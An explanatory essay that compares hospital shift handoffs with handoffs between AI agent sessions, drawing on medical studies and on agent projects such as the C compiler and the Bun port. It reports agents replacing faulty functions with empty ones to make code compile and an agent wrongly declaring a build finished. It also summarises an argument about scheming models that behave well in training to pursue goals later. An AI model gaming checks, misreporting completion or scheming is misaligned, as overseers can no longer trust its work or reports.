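# Where evidence from human shift changes fails to carry over to chains of AI agent sessions

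## What passes from one worker to the next, in hospitals and in AI agents

A handoff is the transfer of unfinished work from one worker, human or AI, to the next. Hospitals need handoffs because patients need care around the clock and nurses and doctors have to sleep. AI agents are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as a file editor or a command line. They need handoffs because a model can take into account only a limited amount of text at once, and a large task soon produces more than that. Developers therefore split such a task over several runs of the agent, and they often compare the break between runs to a shift change.

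If handoffs between AI agents resemble handoffs between people, decades of research on human handoffs apply to agents too. Some people expect agent handoffs to cause fewer problems than human ones, some expect them to cause more, and some think hospitals' methods will work for agents with little change. Judging between these views requires knowing what happens in each kind of handoff.

### A shift change in intensive care

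For *Medical handovers*, Harms, Stukker and colleagues (2025) filmed 12 simulated handoffs between resident physicians at a Dutch teaching hospital. The residents worked from the cases of former intensive care patients, beside a manikin in a hospital bed, and each handoff took between four and seven minutes. The doctor who stops work is called the predecessor, and the doctor who continues it is called the successor.

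The predecessor usually began with the patient's name and age, then gave the reason for admission, the medical history and the events that had led to the admission. The predecessor then described the clinical situation, went through the tasks for the coming shift and the points to watch, and finally took the successor's questions. Before the description of the clinical situation, the successor said little beyond "yes" and "hmhm". Successors asked some questions during that description, but they often had to talk over the predecessor. Most questions came at the end. In half of the handoffs the predecessor invited them, and in the other half the successor started asking without an invitation. One predecessor checked their notes for anything missing and thought they had covered everything, but the successor then asked about allergies.

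*Patient Safety and Quality* (2008), a handbook for nurses from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), defines a handoff as a transfer of information "along with authority and responsibility", with an opportunity to ask questions. After the conversation, the successor, rather than the predecessor, is responsible for the patient.

The predecessor still does not pass on everything they have learned. A nurse who has watched a patient for eight hours may sense that he is getting worse before any measurement shows it. This is usually called tacit knowledge, meaning what a worker knows from experience and has not written down, or could not. Knowing how to hand over is itself an example. Most of the residents whom Harms and colleagues filmed had no formal training in it and had learned by watching others.

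### A coding agent with a full context window

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to move a web application from one database to another. The agent starts with an empty context window, which is the maximum amount of text its model can process at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). A session is one continuous run of the agent, starting from an empty window. During the session, the window fills with the company's instructions, the files the agent opens, the output of every command and the agent's own reasoning. The log is the complete record of what the agent saw and did in the session, including its reasoning if the developer keeps it.

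After several hours, the agent has converted two thirds of the database queries. One test still fails, but only when it runs directly after one specific test. The agent has tried two fixes, and neither worked. Its context window is nearly full.

What happens next depends on the harness, the software around the model that starts sessions, supplies tools and files, and passes work on. One option is compaction, in which the harness replaces the earlier part of the session with a summary so that the same session can go on. The other is a context reset, which ends the session and starts a new one that receives only the files and a handoff note, a short text that the predecessor writes for the successor in place of the log. A reset runs roughly as follows:

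1. The token count passes a threshold, and the harness instructs the agent to write a handoff note.
2. The agent writes perhaps a page on what it has finished, what remains, and how to run the tests.
3. The harness saves the note beside the files and ends the session.
4. The harness opens a new session, with an empty window, and puts the note into it.
5. The successor reads the note, opens the files it needs, runs the tests and carries on.

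A chain is a series of such sessions, each continuing the work of the one before. The application's files correspond to the patient, since the successor can still examine them. But the successor can't ask its predecessor questions, as hospital staff can ask about a patient's allergies, because the predecessor's session ends before the successor's begins. If the predecessor's note includes the failing test but leaves out the two repairs that did not work, the successor may well try both again.

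Handoff loss is how much worse a chain of workers does than one worker who keeps the whole history. In the example, it would include the hours the successor spends on the two useless repairs and any fault in the application caused by a fact lost in the handoff. For long work, there may be no single worker to compare against, because no nurse stays on duty for three weeks and no agent can hold more than its context window. Measuring the loss cleanly therefore requires a task short enough for one worker to finish alone.

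How much is lost at handoffs matters for AI safety. If chains of short sessions do nearly as well as one agent that runs for weeks, companies have less commercial reason to train agents on long-horizon objectives, which reward results that arrive only after a long stretch of work. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) discusses such training as one possible source of goals that extend beyond the training episode, the span of activity over which training rewards a model. A model with such goals might behave well in training only so that it can pursue them later. Handoff losses are only loosely linked to this danger, because companies may train on long tasks for other reasons, and a chain of short sessions could carry a long-range aim forward in its notes. Still, the larger the handoff loss, the greater the demand for long-running agents would be.

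### What a human handoff costs, and what it brings

The most obvious drawback of a handover is the time it takes. *Handover patterns*, an observational study of critical care physicians, reports that the average handover session lasted 30 minutes for nine or ten patients, or about three minutes per patient. The time spent on a single patient ranged from nine seconds to more than seven minutes. It varied considerably with who was speaking, but the speaker's years of experience made no significant difference.

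Outgoing staff also leave out facts. Rickard, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical handover communication at maternity shift changes and women's safety in Banjul*, observed 110 shift changes in the three maternity hospitals of the Gambian capital. Nurses and midwives handed over 666 of the 845 women on the wards and left out the other 179. They passed on a median of six of the 28 topics on a checklist for each woman. They gave a management plan for 45 percent of the women and mentioned allergies for none.

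A count like this overstates the harm somewhat, because leaving things out is part of the skill. Staff covered a median of ten topics for women in active labor, eight for women at high risk, and five for the rest, so they said more about the patients in greater danger. Selectivity does not explain the omissions in Sunnybrook's *Always Connect*, an article from a Toronto hospital that looked only at clinically important problems from the night before. Across 26 morning handoffs, the trainee who had been on call failed to mention 40 percent of these problems. The trainee had also put no note in the patient's record for 86 percent of the problems, so a successor who wasn't told about one would usually have found nothing in writing.

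Other facts reach the next worker with errors. One study that AHRQ summarizes found that shift reports matched the patients' actual condition 70 percent of the time. *Nursing handovers as resilient points of care* (Drach-Zahavy and Hadid, 2015) examined 200 nurse handoffs and found dosage discrepancies in 23 percent of them. Such figures seldom show whether the report was wrong or the recipient misunderstood it.

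The loss of tacit knowledge is the hardest to count, because a checklist can't include what nobody has put into words. Traces of this knowledge appear on the private scraps of paper that nurses keep during a shift. According to AHRQ, nurses use them for to-do lists and also for their impressions of the patient and the family. Nobody else has easy access to these scraps. On the wards in Banjul, some handoffs consisted of a single remark, such as "stable" or "you know her". The second remark is enough only if the successor does know the patient.

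A shift change can also leave it unclear who is in charge. Patient Safety Solutions' *Update on Handoffs* (2010), a newsletter, describes a problem that Cheung and colleagues noted in emergency departments. When the departing physician stays to finish paperwork, nurses may keep going to that physician for decisions, and the physician who is now accountable for the patient does not hear about those decisions. By contrast, at five of the shift changes in Banjul, the outgoing staff had left before the next staff arrived, so there was no spoken handoff.

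But shift changes also have two benefits. The more obvious one is that the new worker is rested. AHRQ reproduces figures from Scott and colleagues (2006) on critical care nurses, who made an error in 2 percent of shifts of up to eight hours, 3 percent of shifts between eight and twelve hours, and 4 percent of shifts above twelve and a half. Part of this rise is due to exposure, because a shift of twelve and a half hours is over 50 percent longer than one of eight and so gives a nurse more time to make a mistake. Fatigue would account for the rest, which is smaller than the doubling suggests.

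The other benefit is a second look at the case. AHRQ gives the example of a nurse who takes over a patient from another unit, sees no pain medication in the record for the past shift, and asks about it. Her colleague realizes she forgot to record the morphine she gave, and the question prevents an overdose. A successor can catch such an error because she reads the record without her colleague's assumptions.

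Successors do not always question what they are told. Cheung and colleagues also warn of "diagnosis momentum", in which the receiving physician relies too heavily on the departing one's judgment. In recorded handoffs from emergency physicians to hospital doctors, the receiving doctors seldom asked questions or sought verification, according to the same newsletter's summary of Apker and colleagues. Asking questions seems to help a little. Rickard and colleagues found that handoffs with questions passed on about one more topic, with other factors held constant.

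### Invented patients in a chain

It is hard to measure how much information a handoff loses on a real ward, because patients change and staff can look things up. Pothier and colleagues (2005) avoided both problems in *Pilot study to show the loss of important data in nursing handover* by using fictional patients. According to AHRQ, they passed the details of 12 such patients through five consecutive handoffs and counted how many data points remained after each. They tested three methods: speech alone, speech while the successor took notes, and speech with a preprinted sheet containing the patient information.

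*An experimental comparison of handover methods* (Bhabra, Mackeith and colleagues, 2007) used the same design with doctors, again with 12 simulated patients and five handoffs.

| Method | Pothier and colleagues, nurses: share retained over the five handoffs | Bhabra and colleagues, doctors: share retained after the fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Speech alone | 0–26% | 2.5% |
| Speech and own notes | 31–58% | 85.5% |
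| Speech and printed sheet | 96–100% | 99% |

When the nurses relied on speech alone, two of their five handoffs retained no information. These were presumably the last two, since a chain cannot recover a fact that everyone in it has lost. Speech alone also introduced false information, which neither written method did.

In both experiments the methods rank in the same order and a printed sheet almost eliminates the loss, but the results for notes differ widely. That gap matters more as a chain grows longer. If every handoff keeps the same share *r* of the information, then *n* handoffs keep *r* to the power *n*. The doctors' 85.5 percent after five handoffs implies that each one kept about 97 percent. For the nurses, if 31 percent is the figure after the fifth handoff, each kept about 79 percent. Over twenty handoffs, the doctors' rate would leave 53 percent of the information and the nurses'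 rate about 1 percent. The real decline is probably less steep, because facts that have survived several retellings are likely to be the memorable ones. Even so, outcomes can vary widely when the successor gets notes, and small differences in the quality of those notes compound over many sessions.

The sheet did so well because nobody had to reproduce its contents, whereas notes are rewritten by a new person at each handoff. An agent's files also pass from session to session unchanged, but if each session writes a new handoff note from the old one, that note can degrade in the same way as the nurses' notes.

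The experiments make the sheet look better than it is in one respect, because fictional patients do not get better or worse overnight and nobody had to keep the sheet up to date. On real wards, staff have to update it, and one study that AHRQ cites found errors in 67 percent of the sign-out sheets that physicians used.

These experiments also count every data point equally, whether or not anyone would need it. A simulation with students, *Measured and perceived handover effectiveness among nurse, paramedic and medical students*, found the greatest losses in additional background information and in the patient's response to treatment. Staff in Banjul passed on the response to treatment for only 8 percent of women. For a coding agent, the nearest equivalent is the record of what it tried and how that turned out, which the successor lacked in the example of the failing test.

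### Why field results do not carry over directly

The simulated chains measure a loss and little else. No patient depended on the participants, nobody was near the end of a night shift, and the successor had no patient to examine. Studies of real handoffs measure something different, namely whether patients fare better or worse when their care changes hands. All the costs and benefits go into that result together:

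*N* = *L* − *F* − *C*

Here *N* is the net number of errors that a handoff adds, and *L* is the number caused by lost or garbled facts, missing tacit knowledge and unclear responsibility. *F* is the number that a tired predecessor would have made but a rested successor does not, and *C* is the number that the successor catches on a second look. A field study can measure *N*, but it cannot by itself determine *L*, *F* or *C*.

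Suppose a hospital finds no difference between patients with and without a handoff, so *N* is zero. Handoffs there may be harmless and bring no benefit. Or every thousand handoffs may cause ten errors, while rest prevents eight and the second look catches two. The hospital doesn't need to know which is true, but a developer of AI agents does, because the two cases lead to opposite advice. If agents don't tire, *F* is zero for them. Other things being equal, handoffs between agents would then add no errors in the first case and eight per thousand handoffs in the second.

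Even between human workers, the effect of a handover is uncertain. Jones and colleagues (2018) examined Ontario hospital records in *Association Between Handover of Anesthesia Care and Adverse Postoperative Outcomes*. They found that death, readmission or a major complication was 6.8 percentage points more common, after adjustment, when one anesthesiologist handed an operation over completely to another. Meersch and colleagues (2022) assigned such handovers at random in *Effect of Intraoperative Handovers of Anesthesia Care*. The corresponding rates were 30 percent with a handover and 33 percent without, and the difference was not statistically significant.

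Trials that shorten doctors' duty hours also increase the number of handoffs, so their results combine the effects of both changes. AHRQ judges that I-PASS, a structured handoff format, probably improves patient outcomes, but hospitals often introduced it alongside other measures, which makes its own effect hard to isolate.

A human result therefore transfers to agents only if the mechanism behind it is also present in agents. The benefit of a rested nurse transfers if agents get worse late in a long session for a reason that a fresh start removes. The speech-only chains collapsed because people have limited memory for what they have just heard, so that result is weak evidence about agents that receive their predecessor's words as text. Omissions from written notes seem more likely to transfer, because an agent writing a note, like a nurse ending a shift, has to choose what to include before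 anyone knows what the successor will need.

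## The case that handoffs cost AI agents less than people

The case for thinking that handoffs do less harm to agents' work than to people's is that most of the problems with shift changes come from human limitations that agents lack. For example, a harness can keep an agent's log as well as its handoff note, and the log is far more complete than anything a nurse could write during a shift. The agent has to choose what to put in the note only if the note replaces the log.

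### Human limitations that agents lack

A hospital shift ends at a fixed hour, even if a patient has just got worse. A context window also runs out eventually, but the harness can end the session earlier, when little is unfinished. In the database move example, the harness could end the session before the agent starts on the failing test or after the agent has repaired it. Stopping early has little downside, although each new session uses some tokens to relearn the project. The successor also doesn't have to start at once, because source code doesn't change overnight the way a patient's condition may. This advantage shrinks if the agent is monitoring a live system, and it disappears if a single problem takes more than a full context window.

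Keeping records takes a nurse's time, and busy staff skip it, as the trainees on call in Toronto often did. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, continuously saves each session to a transcript file on the user's computer, according to Anthropic's documentation. The agent does no extra work for this and cannot forget an entry. The log of a full session would take up most of the successor's context window, but the successor can search it for the name of the failing test instead of reading it all. There is also evidence that switching agents does no harm if the successor receives the whole log.

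People on consecutive shifts also differ in training, experience and jargon, so a remark that is clear to one may confuse the next. Two sessions of the same model have the same skills and use words the same way, so the first doesn't have to guess which terms to explain to the second, though shared training may have drawbacks too.

Finally, a junior doctor may not want to question a senior one, and a nurse may prefer not to mention a mistake. An agent has no career to protect, and a developer can instruct its successor to question everything without offending anyone.

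### Reopening, copying and rewinding a session

The model does not change while it works, so one session differs from another only in the text in its context window. Anyone who has saved that text can restore the session, an option that no hospital has.

According to Anthropic, each new Claude Code session starts by default with a fresh context window and no conversation history. But if the harness in the database example has saved the predecessor's session, it can reopen that session and ask which repairs the agent tried. The answer can draw on everything in the log, including what the note left out. If the window was nearly full, though, there is room for only a few questions. The reopened session also contains only the saved text, so questioning it amounts to having the model read the log again, whereas a nurse who answers the phone at home may remember something she never wrote down.

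A developer can also copy a session, have three successors each try a different repair from the same state, and keep the best repair. Or the developer can restore the session to a point before a mistake and continue from there.

Both Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, offer these functions. According to OpenAI's *Codex CLI features*, a resumed session keeps its transcript, plan history and approvals, and users can return to an earlier message and start a new branch there. Codex leaves reversing file changes to Git, which stores successive versions of files. Anthropic's development kit for agents lets a program start a new session from a copy of an old one's history, so a harness can do this without a person. The saved session must be on the same machine unless the developer copies transcripts to shared storage.

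Claude Code can also reverse file changes itself. It saves the state of the files as a checkpoint before each user prompt, and the user can later restore the files, the conversation or both. Restoring only the files is especially useful after a failed repair, because it removes the bad code but keeps the record that the repair failed. According to Anthropic, Claude Code keeps file snapshots for only the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and by default deletes them after about 30 days. Anthropic also says that it does not reverse changes the agent made through shell commands, and usually does not reverse those made by subagents, which are helpers that the main agent starts. No function of this kind can take back an email that the agent has sent.

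### A million handoffs without an error

The best experimental support for the optimistic view comes from *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), which used the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *D* disks takes 2^*D* − 1 moves, which is 1,048,575 moves for 20 disks. When leading models had to write out the whole solution by themselves, they usually managed five or six disks but failed almost every time with more.

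Meyerson and colleagues instead made a separate call for each move to GPT-4.1 mini, a small and fairly cheap model. Each call included the rules, a strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returned its move and the resulting position, and the harness passed both to the next call. The task involved over a million handoffs, each with a note of a few lines.

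Each call had to write out the disk positions anew, so an error could have entered the note and persisted, as happened when nurses handed over information about invented patients by speech alone. The harness prevented this by collecting several independent answers for each step and accepting one when it was three votes ahead of every other. The vote covered the new disk positions as well as the move. The harness also discarded any answer longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because such answers were more likely to be wrong.

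Suppose that a single answer is correct with probability *p*, and that all the wrong answers agree with each other, which is the worst case. If the winner needs a lead of *k* votes, the correct answer wins with probability

*p*<sup>*k*</sup> / (*p*<sup>*k*</sup> + (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>)

About one in a thousand of the model's shorter answers was wrong. Without voting, a run of this length would contain around a thousand errors. A lead of two votes reduces the error rate to about one in a million steps, which gives a 35 percent chance of a perfect run. A lead of three reduces it to about one in a billion and raises the chance to 99.9 percent.

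These figures assume that errors are independent, but a few steps were much harder for the model than the rest, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. Even so, the system completed all the moves without an error.

The experiment shows that many handoffs do not by themselves cause a loss. But the puzzle is unusually easy to hand off, because the right move depends only on the position, the previous move and the strategy, and each call receives all three. What earlier calls tried, and why, doesn't matter. In the database example, the two failed repairs matter a great deal, and the current files do not show them.

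Voting also depends on the puzzle. Two correct answers to a Hanoi step are identical, so software can count them, but two correct repairs to a program seldom match line for line. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost of their method rises exponentially with the number of steps in each call, because longer answers match less often. They say they tested only whether models can carry out a plan, not whether they can devise one, and that they took the division into steps as given. They argue that if more work could be done this way, it would be safer, because developers can more easily restrict and audit an agent that sees only one small step.

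### A compiler and a port

Large software projects come closer to ordinary work. Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a February 2026 project at Anthropic in which agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a processor can run. The compiler can build the Linux operating system. Each session started in a fresh container, an isolated copy of the working environment, with no memory of earlier sessions. The agents relied on the shared code, progress files and a folder of text files that showed which agent was working on which task.

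*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the second project, in which agents ported Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, by translating its code from the programming language Zig into Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig in 1,448 files. Before the agents wrote any Rust, Sumner spent about three hours with Claude working out how to translate common patterns, and Claude saved the result as a guide for later sessions. Other agents then produced a table showing how long each piece of data should stay in memory.

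| | C compiler (Carlini) | Bun (Sumner) |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of work | Nearly 2,000 sessions, 16 agents in parallel | About 50 workflows, up to 64 agents at a time |
| Time | Two weeks | 11 days |
| Cost of model use | Just under $20,000 | About $165,000 |
| Human part | Designed the harness and tests, with no active supervision of sessions | One engineer monitored the workflows and changed their instructions |

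Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. The costs in the table exclude human labor, which did much to keep later sessions from repeating earlier mistakes. For example, when Sumner asked for code that compiled, some agents replaced faulty functions with empty ones. He changed the instructions, and the problem stopped within a few hours. Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment.

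Both men work for Anthropic, which sells the model they used and acquired Bun in 2025. Some outside evidence supports their results. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) inspected his own copy of Claude Code and found signs that it was running the Rust version of Bun. He also quotes a review by Chris Lattner, the creator of the Swift programming language, that calls the C compiler a "competent textbook implementation". But neither project compared its chain of sessions with one worker who kept the whole history, so neither measured how much was lost in the handoffs.

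### Parallel work and succession

The numbers in the table also overstate how much work changed hands, because some of the work was done in parallel, with agents handling separate parts at the same time. A handoff occurs only when one worker takes over from another. At one stage of the port, Bun's new code had about 16,000 compiler errors, and the harness divided them among 64 agents. An agent fixing an error in one file seldom needs to know how another agent fixed an error elsewhere.

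Agents in the port did sometimes take over work from one another. One agent translated a file, two others reviewed the translation, and a fourth applied their corrections. Sumner believes that an agent, like a human programmer, tends to favor the code it has written, so he had separate sessions do the reviewing. The reviewers saw the changed code but none of the author's reasoning, and they were told to assume the code was wrong. They once caught a mistake that would have made Bun free the same memory twice, although the code compiled and looked plausible. The reviews gave every line the second look that a shift change brings, and they worked without the predecessor's log.

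Carlini's project involved longer chains, with nearly 2,000 sessions among 16 agents, or about 125 consecutive sessions per agent. But an agent normally finished its task and merged its changes into the shared code before its session ended. The next session usually picked the most obvious remaining problem, so few successors can have inherited a half-finished repair. The harness therefore followed the argument about timing, and the project provides little evidence about handoffs in the middle of a difficult problem. For such problems, the agents often kept a list of failed approaches, which the note in the database example lacked.

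### How much the tests carried

An agent in either project could learn most of what remained to be done by running a program. A successor can see from a failing test that something is broken, even if its predecessor didn't mention it. The tests thus served the same purpose as the printed sheet in the experiments with invented patients, but they also gave an up-to-date result each time an agent ran them.

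The compiler project slowed down when the tests no longer split the work among the agents. Once the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, all 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini solved this with a new test that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the kernel then failed, the problem was in the files the agents' compiler had handled. This let each agent track down a different bug without being told where to look.

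Both projects had a reliable standard to check against before the first session began. The port had to behave like the old Bun, whose tests made over a million individual checks, and the C compiler could be compared with GCC. The Hanoi puzzle was similar in that its strategy was supplied.

Work did get lost between sessions where the tests had gaps. The Rust version of Bun passed the entire test suite on every platform but still had 19 known regressions, faults absent from the old version, which Bun's developers have since fixed. In one case, an agent gave a storage setting a temporary value of 64, where the original used 2,048. The agent noted in a comment that a later phase would supply the proper value, but this never happened, and large projects ran into the lower limit. No test had failed, so later agents had only the comment to remind them. In the compiler project, new features often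 broke old ones, and Carlini warns that it is easy to see tests pass and wrongly assume that the job is done.

Many tasks have no such tests. Suppose several sessions investigate why a company is losing customers. An early session ignores one survey because it finds it unreliable, but leaves this out of its note, and a later session bases its conclusion on that survey. The report looks finished, with no sign of the error. The company could restore an earlier session, but only if someone notices the mistake. It could also run five copies of the later session, but all five might trust the survey, and a vote would then confirm the error. Reopening the early session would settle the matter if the later one thought to ask about the survey.

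The other advantages do not depend on a test. The harness can still choose a good moment for the handoff, the two sessions still use words in the same way, and the log still contains the reason for rejecting the survey. For work of this kind, the case that handoffs do less harm to agents' work than to people's depends mainly on whether the successor reads that reason in the log and gives it as much weight as its predecessor did.

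## The case that handoffs cost AI agents more than people

A complete log helps only if the successor knows what to look for in it. A nurse coming on duty already knows the ward, and often the patient, but an agent starts a session knowing nothing about the project. People who expect handoffs to disrupt agents' work more than human work start from this difference. They add that agents have to hand over more often and don't get better at a job by doing it.

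### A shift change without memory

*Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (Anthropic, November 2025) compares a long agent task to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift. A real shift change is much easier, because the incoming nurse already knows where the equipment is, which doctor to call and how the unit does things. She may have looked after the same patient yesterday, which is why "you know her" could pass for a handoff in Banjul. If something is unclear, she can phone the colleague who has just left. A harness can offer something like that call by reopening a saved session, but the next agent has to notice that there is something to ask, and it has less background knowledge than the nurse to help it notice.

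Nurses also return to the same patients. If two of them alternate on a patient, every handoff after the first goes to someone who already remembers the case, and the notes only have to cover the last twelve hours. In a chain of agent sessions, an earlier session normally doesn't take over again. The experiments with invented patients passed each case to a new person every time, so in this respect they are more like a chain of agent sessions than a ward.

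Anthropic's comparison is slightly too harsh, because a new session still has all of the model's general skill, and the harness usually gives it a file of standing instructions. A fairer comparison would be a ward staffed only by well-trained agency nurses who have never worked there before and won't work there again.

Anthropic saw two kinds of failure when it asked Claude Opus 4.5 to build a copy of the claude.ai website from a short prompt, over many context windows. In the first, the agent tried to build too much at once and ran out of context in the middle of a feature. The agent in the next session found the feature half finished and undocumented, had to guess what had happened, and spent a lot of time getting the basic application to work again. In the second, which tended to come later in a project, an agent starting a new session saw that a lot already worked and declared the job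 done. An engineer who had been there the day before would be unlikely to make the second mistake, because she would remember what was missing. Anthropic redesigned the harness in response, so these failures are evidence about handoffs with little preparation rather than about the best that agents can do.

### A limit that people do not have

Context windows now hold hundreds of thousands of tokens, and some hold a million, or roughly 750,000 English words. A large project can still exceed that. At a rough estimate of ten tokens a line, the old version of Bun would fill five of the largest windows before an agent had changed anything.

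The work itself also takes up space in the context window. Suppose the agent in the database example has a window of 200,000 tokens. It opens 20 files of 500 lines each, which uses about 100,000 tokens on the same estimate. It then runs the tests five times, at 2,000 lines of output each, which uses the other 100,000. The window is now full, without counting the agent's reasoning. A good harness would cut the test output down to the failures, so real sessions can last much longer. But everything the agent has read stays in the window, whether or not it still matters, unless the harness removes it.

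When a request no longer fits in the context window, the model provider rejects it and the session stalls, according to Docker's guide to its own agent. Docker's agent avoids this by default by compacting the session once it has used about 90 percent of the window.

People have no cut-off comparable to an agent's context limit. A nurse who has taken in too much gradually forgets some of it, mostly the parts she isn't using. If a patient gets worse just as her shift ends, she can stay another twenty minutes. She also still remembers what she learned about the patient after she goes home, while an agent's successor starts with an empty context window.

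The limit has become less troublesome as models have improved. Anthropic's harness for building applications at first used context resets because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it neared the end of its context window. Claude Opus 4.5 largely stopped doing this, so Anthropic dropped the resets and ran each build as one continuous session with automatic compaction. *Scaling Managed Agents* cites this as an example of how quickly a harness's assumptions about a model can go out of date. Osmani's *Long-running Agents* (2026) recounts that Anthropic has also reported more than 30 hours of autonomous coding by a Claude Sonnet model in internal tests.

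An agent that resets less often can still lose information, because after a compaction it works from a summary, much as a successor works from a note. Osmani, a software engineer, warns that over many context windows a harness summarizes the original goal, then summarizes the summary, until the goal is no longer precise. A session with ten compactions has ten points at which a fact can disappear.

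### Five handoffs and forty

The number of handoffs matters because losses compound, as they did with the invented patients. If each handoff keeps 95 percent of the important information and each loss is independent of the others, about 77 percent of what the first worker knew is left after five handoffs and about 13 percent after 40.

This overstates the damage to the project as a whole, because workers learn things throughout the chain, and a fact from the second-to-last session crosses only one handoff. If every session adds the same amount of knowledge and every handoff keeps a share *r*, then after *n* handoffs the share of all the accumulated knowledge that remains is

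(1 − *r*<sup>*n*+1</sup>) / ((*n* + 1)(1 − *r*))

| Handoffs | First session's knowledge left, if each handoff keeps 95% | All sessions' knowledge left, if each handoff keeps 95% | First session's knowledge left, if each handoff keeps 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 88% | 95% |
| 10 | 60% | 78% | 90% |
| 20 | 36% | 63% | 82% |
| 40 | 13% | 43% | 67% |

If people pass on 95 percent of the knowledge at each of five handoffs, agents would have to pass on about 99.4 percent at each of 40 to do as well. Losses are greatest for the oldest knowledge, which in a software project often includes the reasons for the basic design. A harness can easily protect some of it by giving every session the original instructions word for word.

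AI agents can change over more often than hospital staff. In Carlini's compiler project, each agent went through around nine sessions a day if it ran without a break, while a hospital ward has two or three shift changes a day.

These percentages are illustrative, and nobody has measured the 95 percent. They also assume that each handoff's losses are independent, so actual losses could be lower or higher. A fact that has survived ten handoffs probably sits in a file that every session reads, so the real curve flattens out. But one loss can also cause others, because a successor that repeats failed repairs uses up part of its context window and has less room to learn anything new.

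The compiler project shows why the arithmetic is not a reliable forecast. If each of the roughly 124 handoffs between one agent's sessions had kept 95 percent of what the first session knew, only about 0.2 percent would have been left at the end, yet the compiler could build Linux. Either the handoffs kept far more than 95 percent, or the later sessions didn't need most of that knowledge handed over because the code and tests supplied it. The frequency argument is therefore strongest for knowledge that a successor can't recover by inspecting the work.

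### Strangers in ten-minute turns

Ought, a research nonprofit, ran experiments in which people worked somewhat as AI agents do. In these experiments, called relay programming, strangers took turns of a few minutes each on a programming problem and left notes for whoever came next. Ought wanted to know whether many people who each see little of a problem can together solve one that would take a single person hours.

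One problem the game's inventor had in mind came from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical puzzles for programmers. The cube of 345 is 41,063,625, and its digits can be rearranged to give two other cubes. The player has to find the smallest cube whose digits can be arranged to give exactly five cubes, including itself. The inventor didn't know how to solve it and expected to make little progress in ten minutes, but was 75 percent confident of solving it alone in five hours. A relay of ten-minute turns would need 30 players and 29 handoffs to fill those five hours. If each handoff preserved 95 percent of the earlier progress, the last player would have 23 percent of what the first one had worked out.

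One of Ought's players said that taking part felt a lot like coming back to a problem he had dropped earlier. If he hadn't noted what he had tried and, above all, what to do next, he lost time and effort. The time limit made this worse, because time spent reading left less for the problem itself. An agent's context window creates the same trade-off, since whatever the successor reads about earlier work leaves less room for new work.

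The players' notes also improved. According to another participant, people at first pushed a problem as far as they could and left haphazard notes, but over time they developed a shared shorthand and common strategies. He found it useful to decide what each part of the work should deliver to the next person before deciding how to do it. Such accounts describe the game without measuring how much handoffs hindered the work, but they suggest that people get better at handing over with practice, even when they are strangers and the turns are very short. A chain of agents gets that improvement only if somebody writes the lessons into the instructions for later sessions.

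### What a newcomer pays

The security blog flyingpenguin, in *Solving Anthropic Memory Gaps in Long-Running Agents*, objects that a shift change is the wrong comparison. Shift workers have the same role and abilities, and they continue one another's work. In Anthropic's harness, a first agent sets what counts as finished and what later agents must not do, which the blog likens to the role of a parent. Osmani compares a context reset to a company bringing in a new engineer. If they are right, the relevant human comparison is the difficulty a newcomer faces.

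METR, an organization that measures what AI agents can do, has a rough estimate of how much longer work takes people who are unfamiliar with the code. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), Kwa and colleagues had outside contractors work on issues from one of METR's own code repositories. The contractors took between 5 and 18 times as long as the repository's regular maintainers.

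Missing local knowledge probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The comparison covered only a few issues, and the maintainers may also have been better at that kind of programming. The contractors also weren't taking over half-finished work with a note from a predecessor, as they would in a handoff, and a good note would presumably have made them faster. Still, a factor of five is large, and these were competent programmers who could read all of the code.

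A contractor who stays on a project has to learn it mostly once, and by the tenth issue should be well on the way to becoming a maintainer. An agent has to learn it again every session. This takes the agent less time, because it can read the project's files in minutes, but the reading still uses part of its context window. If it takes 30,000 tokens out of 200,000, then 15 percent of every session's capacity goes to relearning the project. Skipping this step is usually worse. Anthropic's *Long-Running Claude for Scientific Research* (2026) advises giving each new session explicit instructions to read the current status and next steps before writing any code, since it may otherwise start work without understanding what others have done.

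In *Long-running Claude for scientific computing*, Mishra-Sharma (2026) describes having Claude Opus 4.6 write a program that predicts the statistical properties of the afterglow of the Big Bang. This kind of program is hard to split among agents, because a small error in how it models the early universe can subtly shift every result that follows. He considered it better suited to a single agent working through the calculations in order, with restarts along the way.

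He had the agent record its failed approaches and why they failed. In his example entry, the agent notes that one method for solving the equations was unsuitable and that it had switched to another. A line like that takes very little effort to write and may save a session hours. But the agent also spent hours on bugs that a cosmologist would have spotted immediately, and it had trouble with the field's differing mathematical conventions.

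Handoffs affect whether those last mistakes stop, but did not cause them, because the first session had no more experience of cosmology than the later ones. A young researcher who has lost a day to a wrong convention will be suspicious of conventions for years, but the agent will be suspicious in the next session only if it wrote the lesson down in words general enough to apply to a different bug.

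The project still succeeded on its own terms. Within a few days the program agreed with the established one to better than one percent across its outputs, although it was not accurate enough everywhere for production use. Expert groups had taken months to years to write comparable programs with fewer features. Agents can evidently lose a lot at handoffs and still succeed when they work this fast and have a reference program to check against. But their speed is little evidence of how much better one uninterrupted worker with the same abilities would have done.

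### Learning on the job

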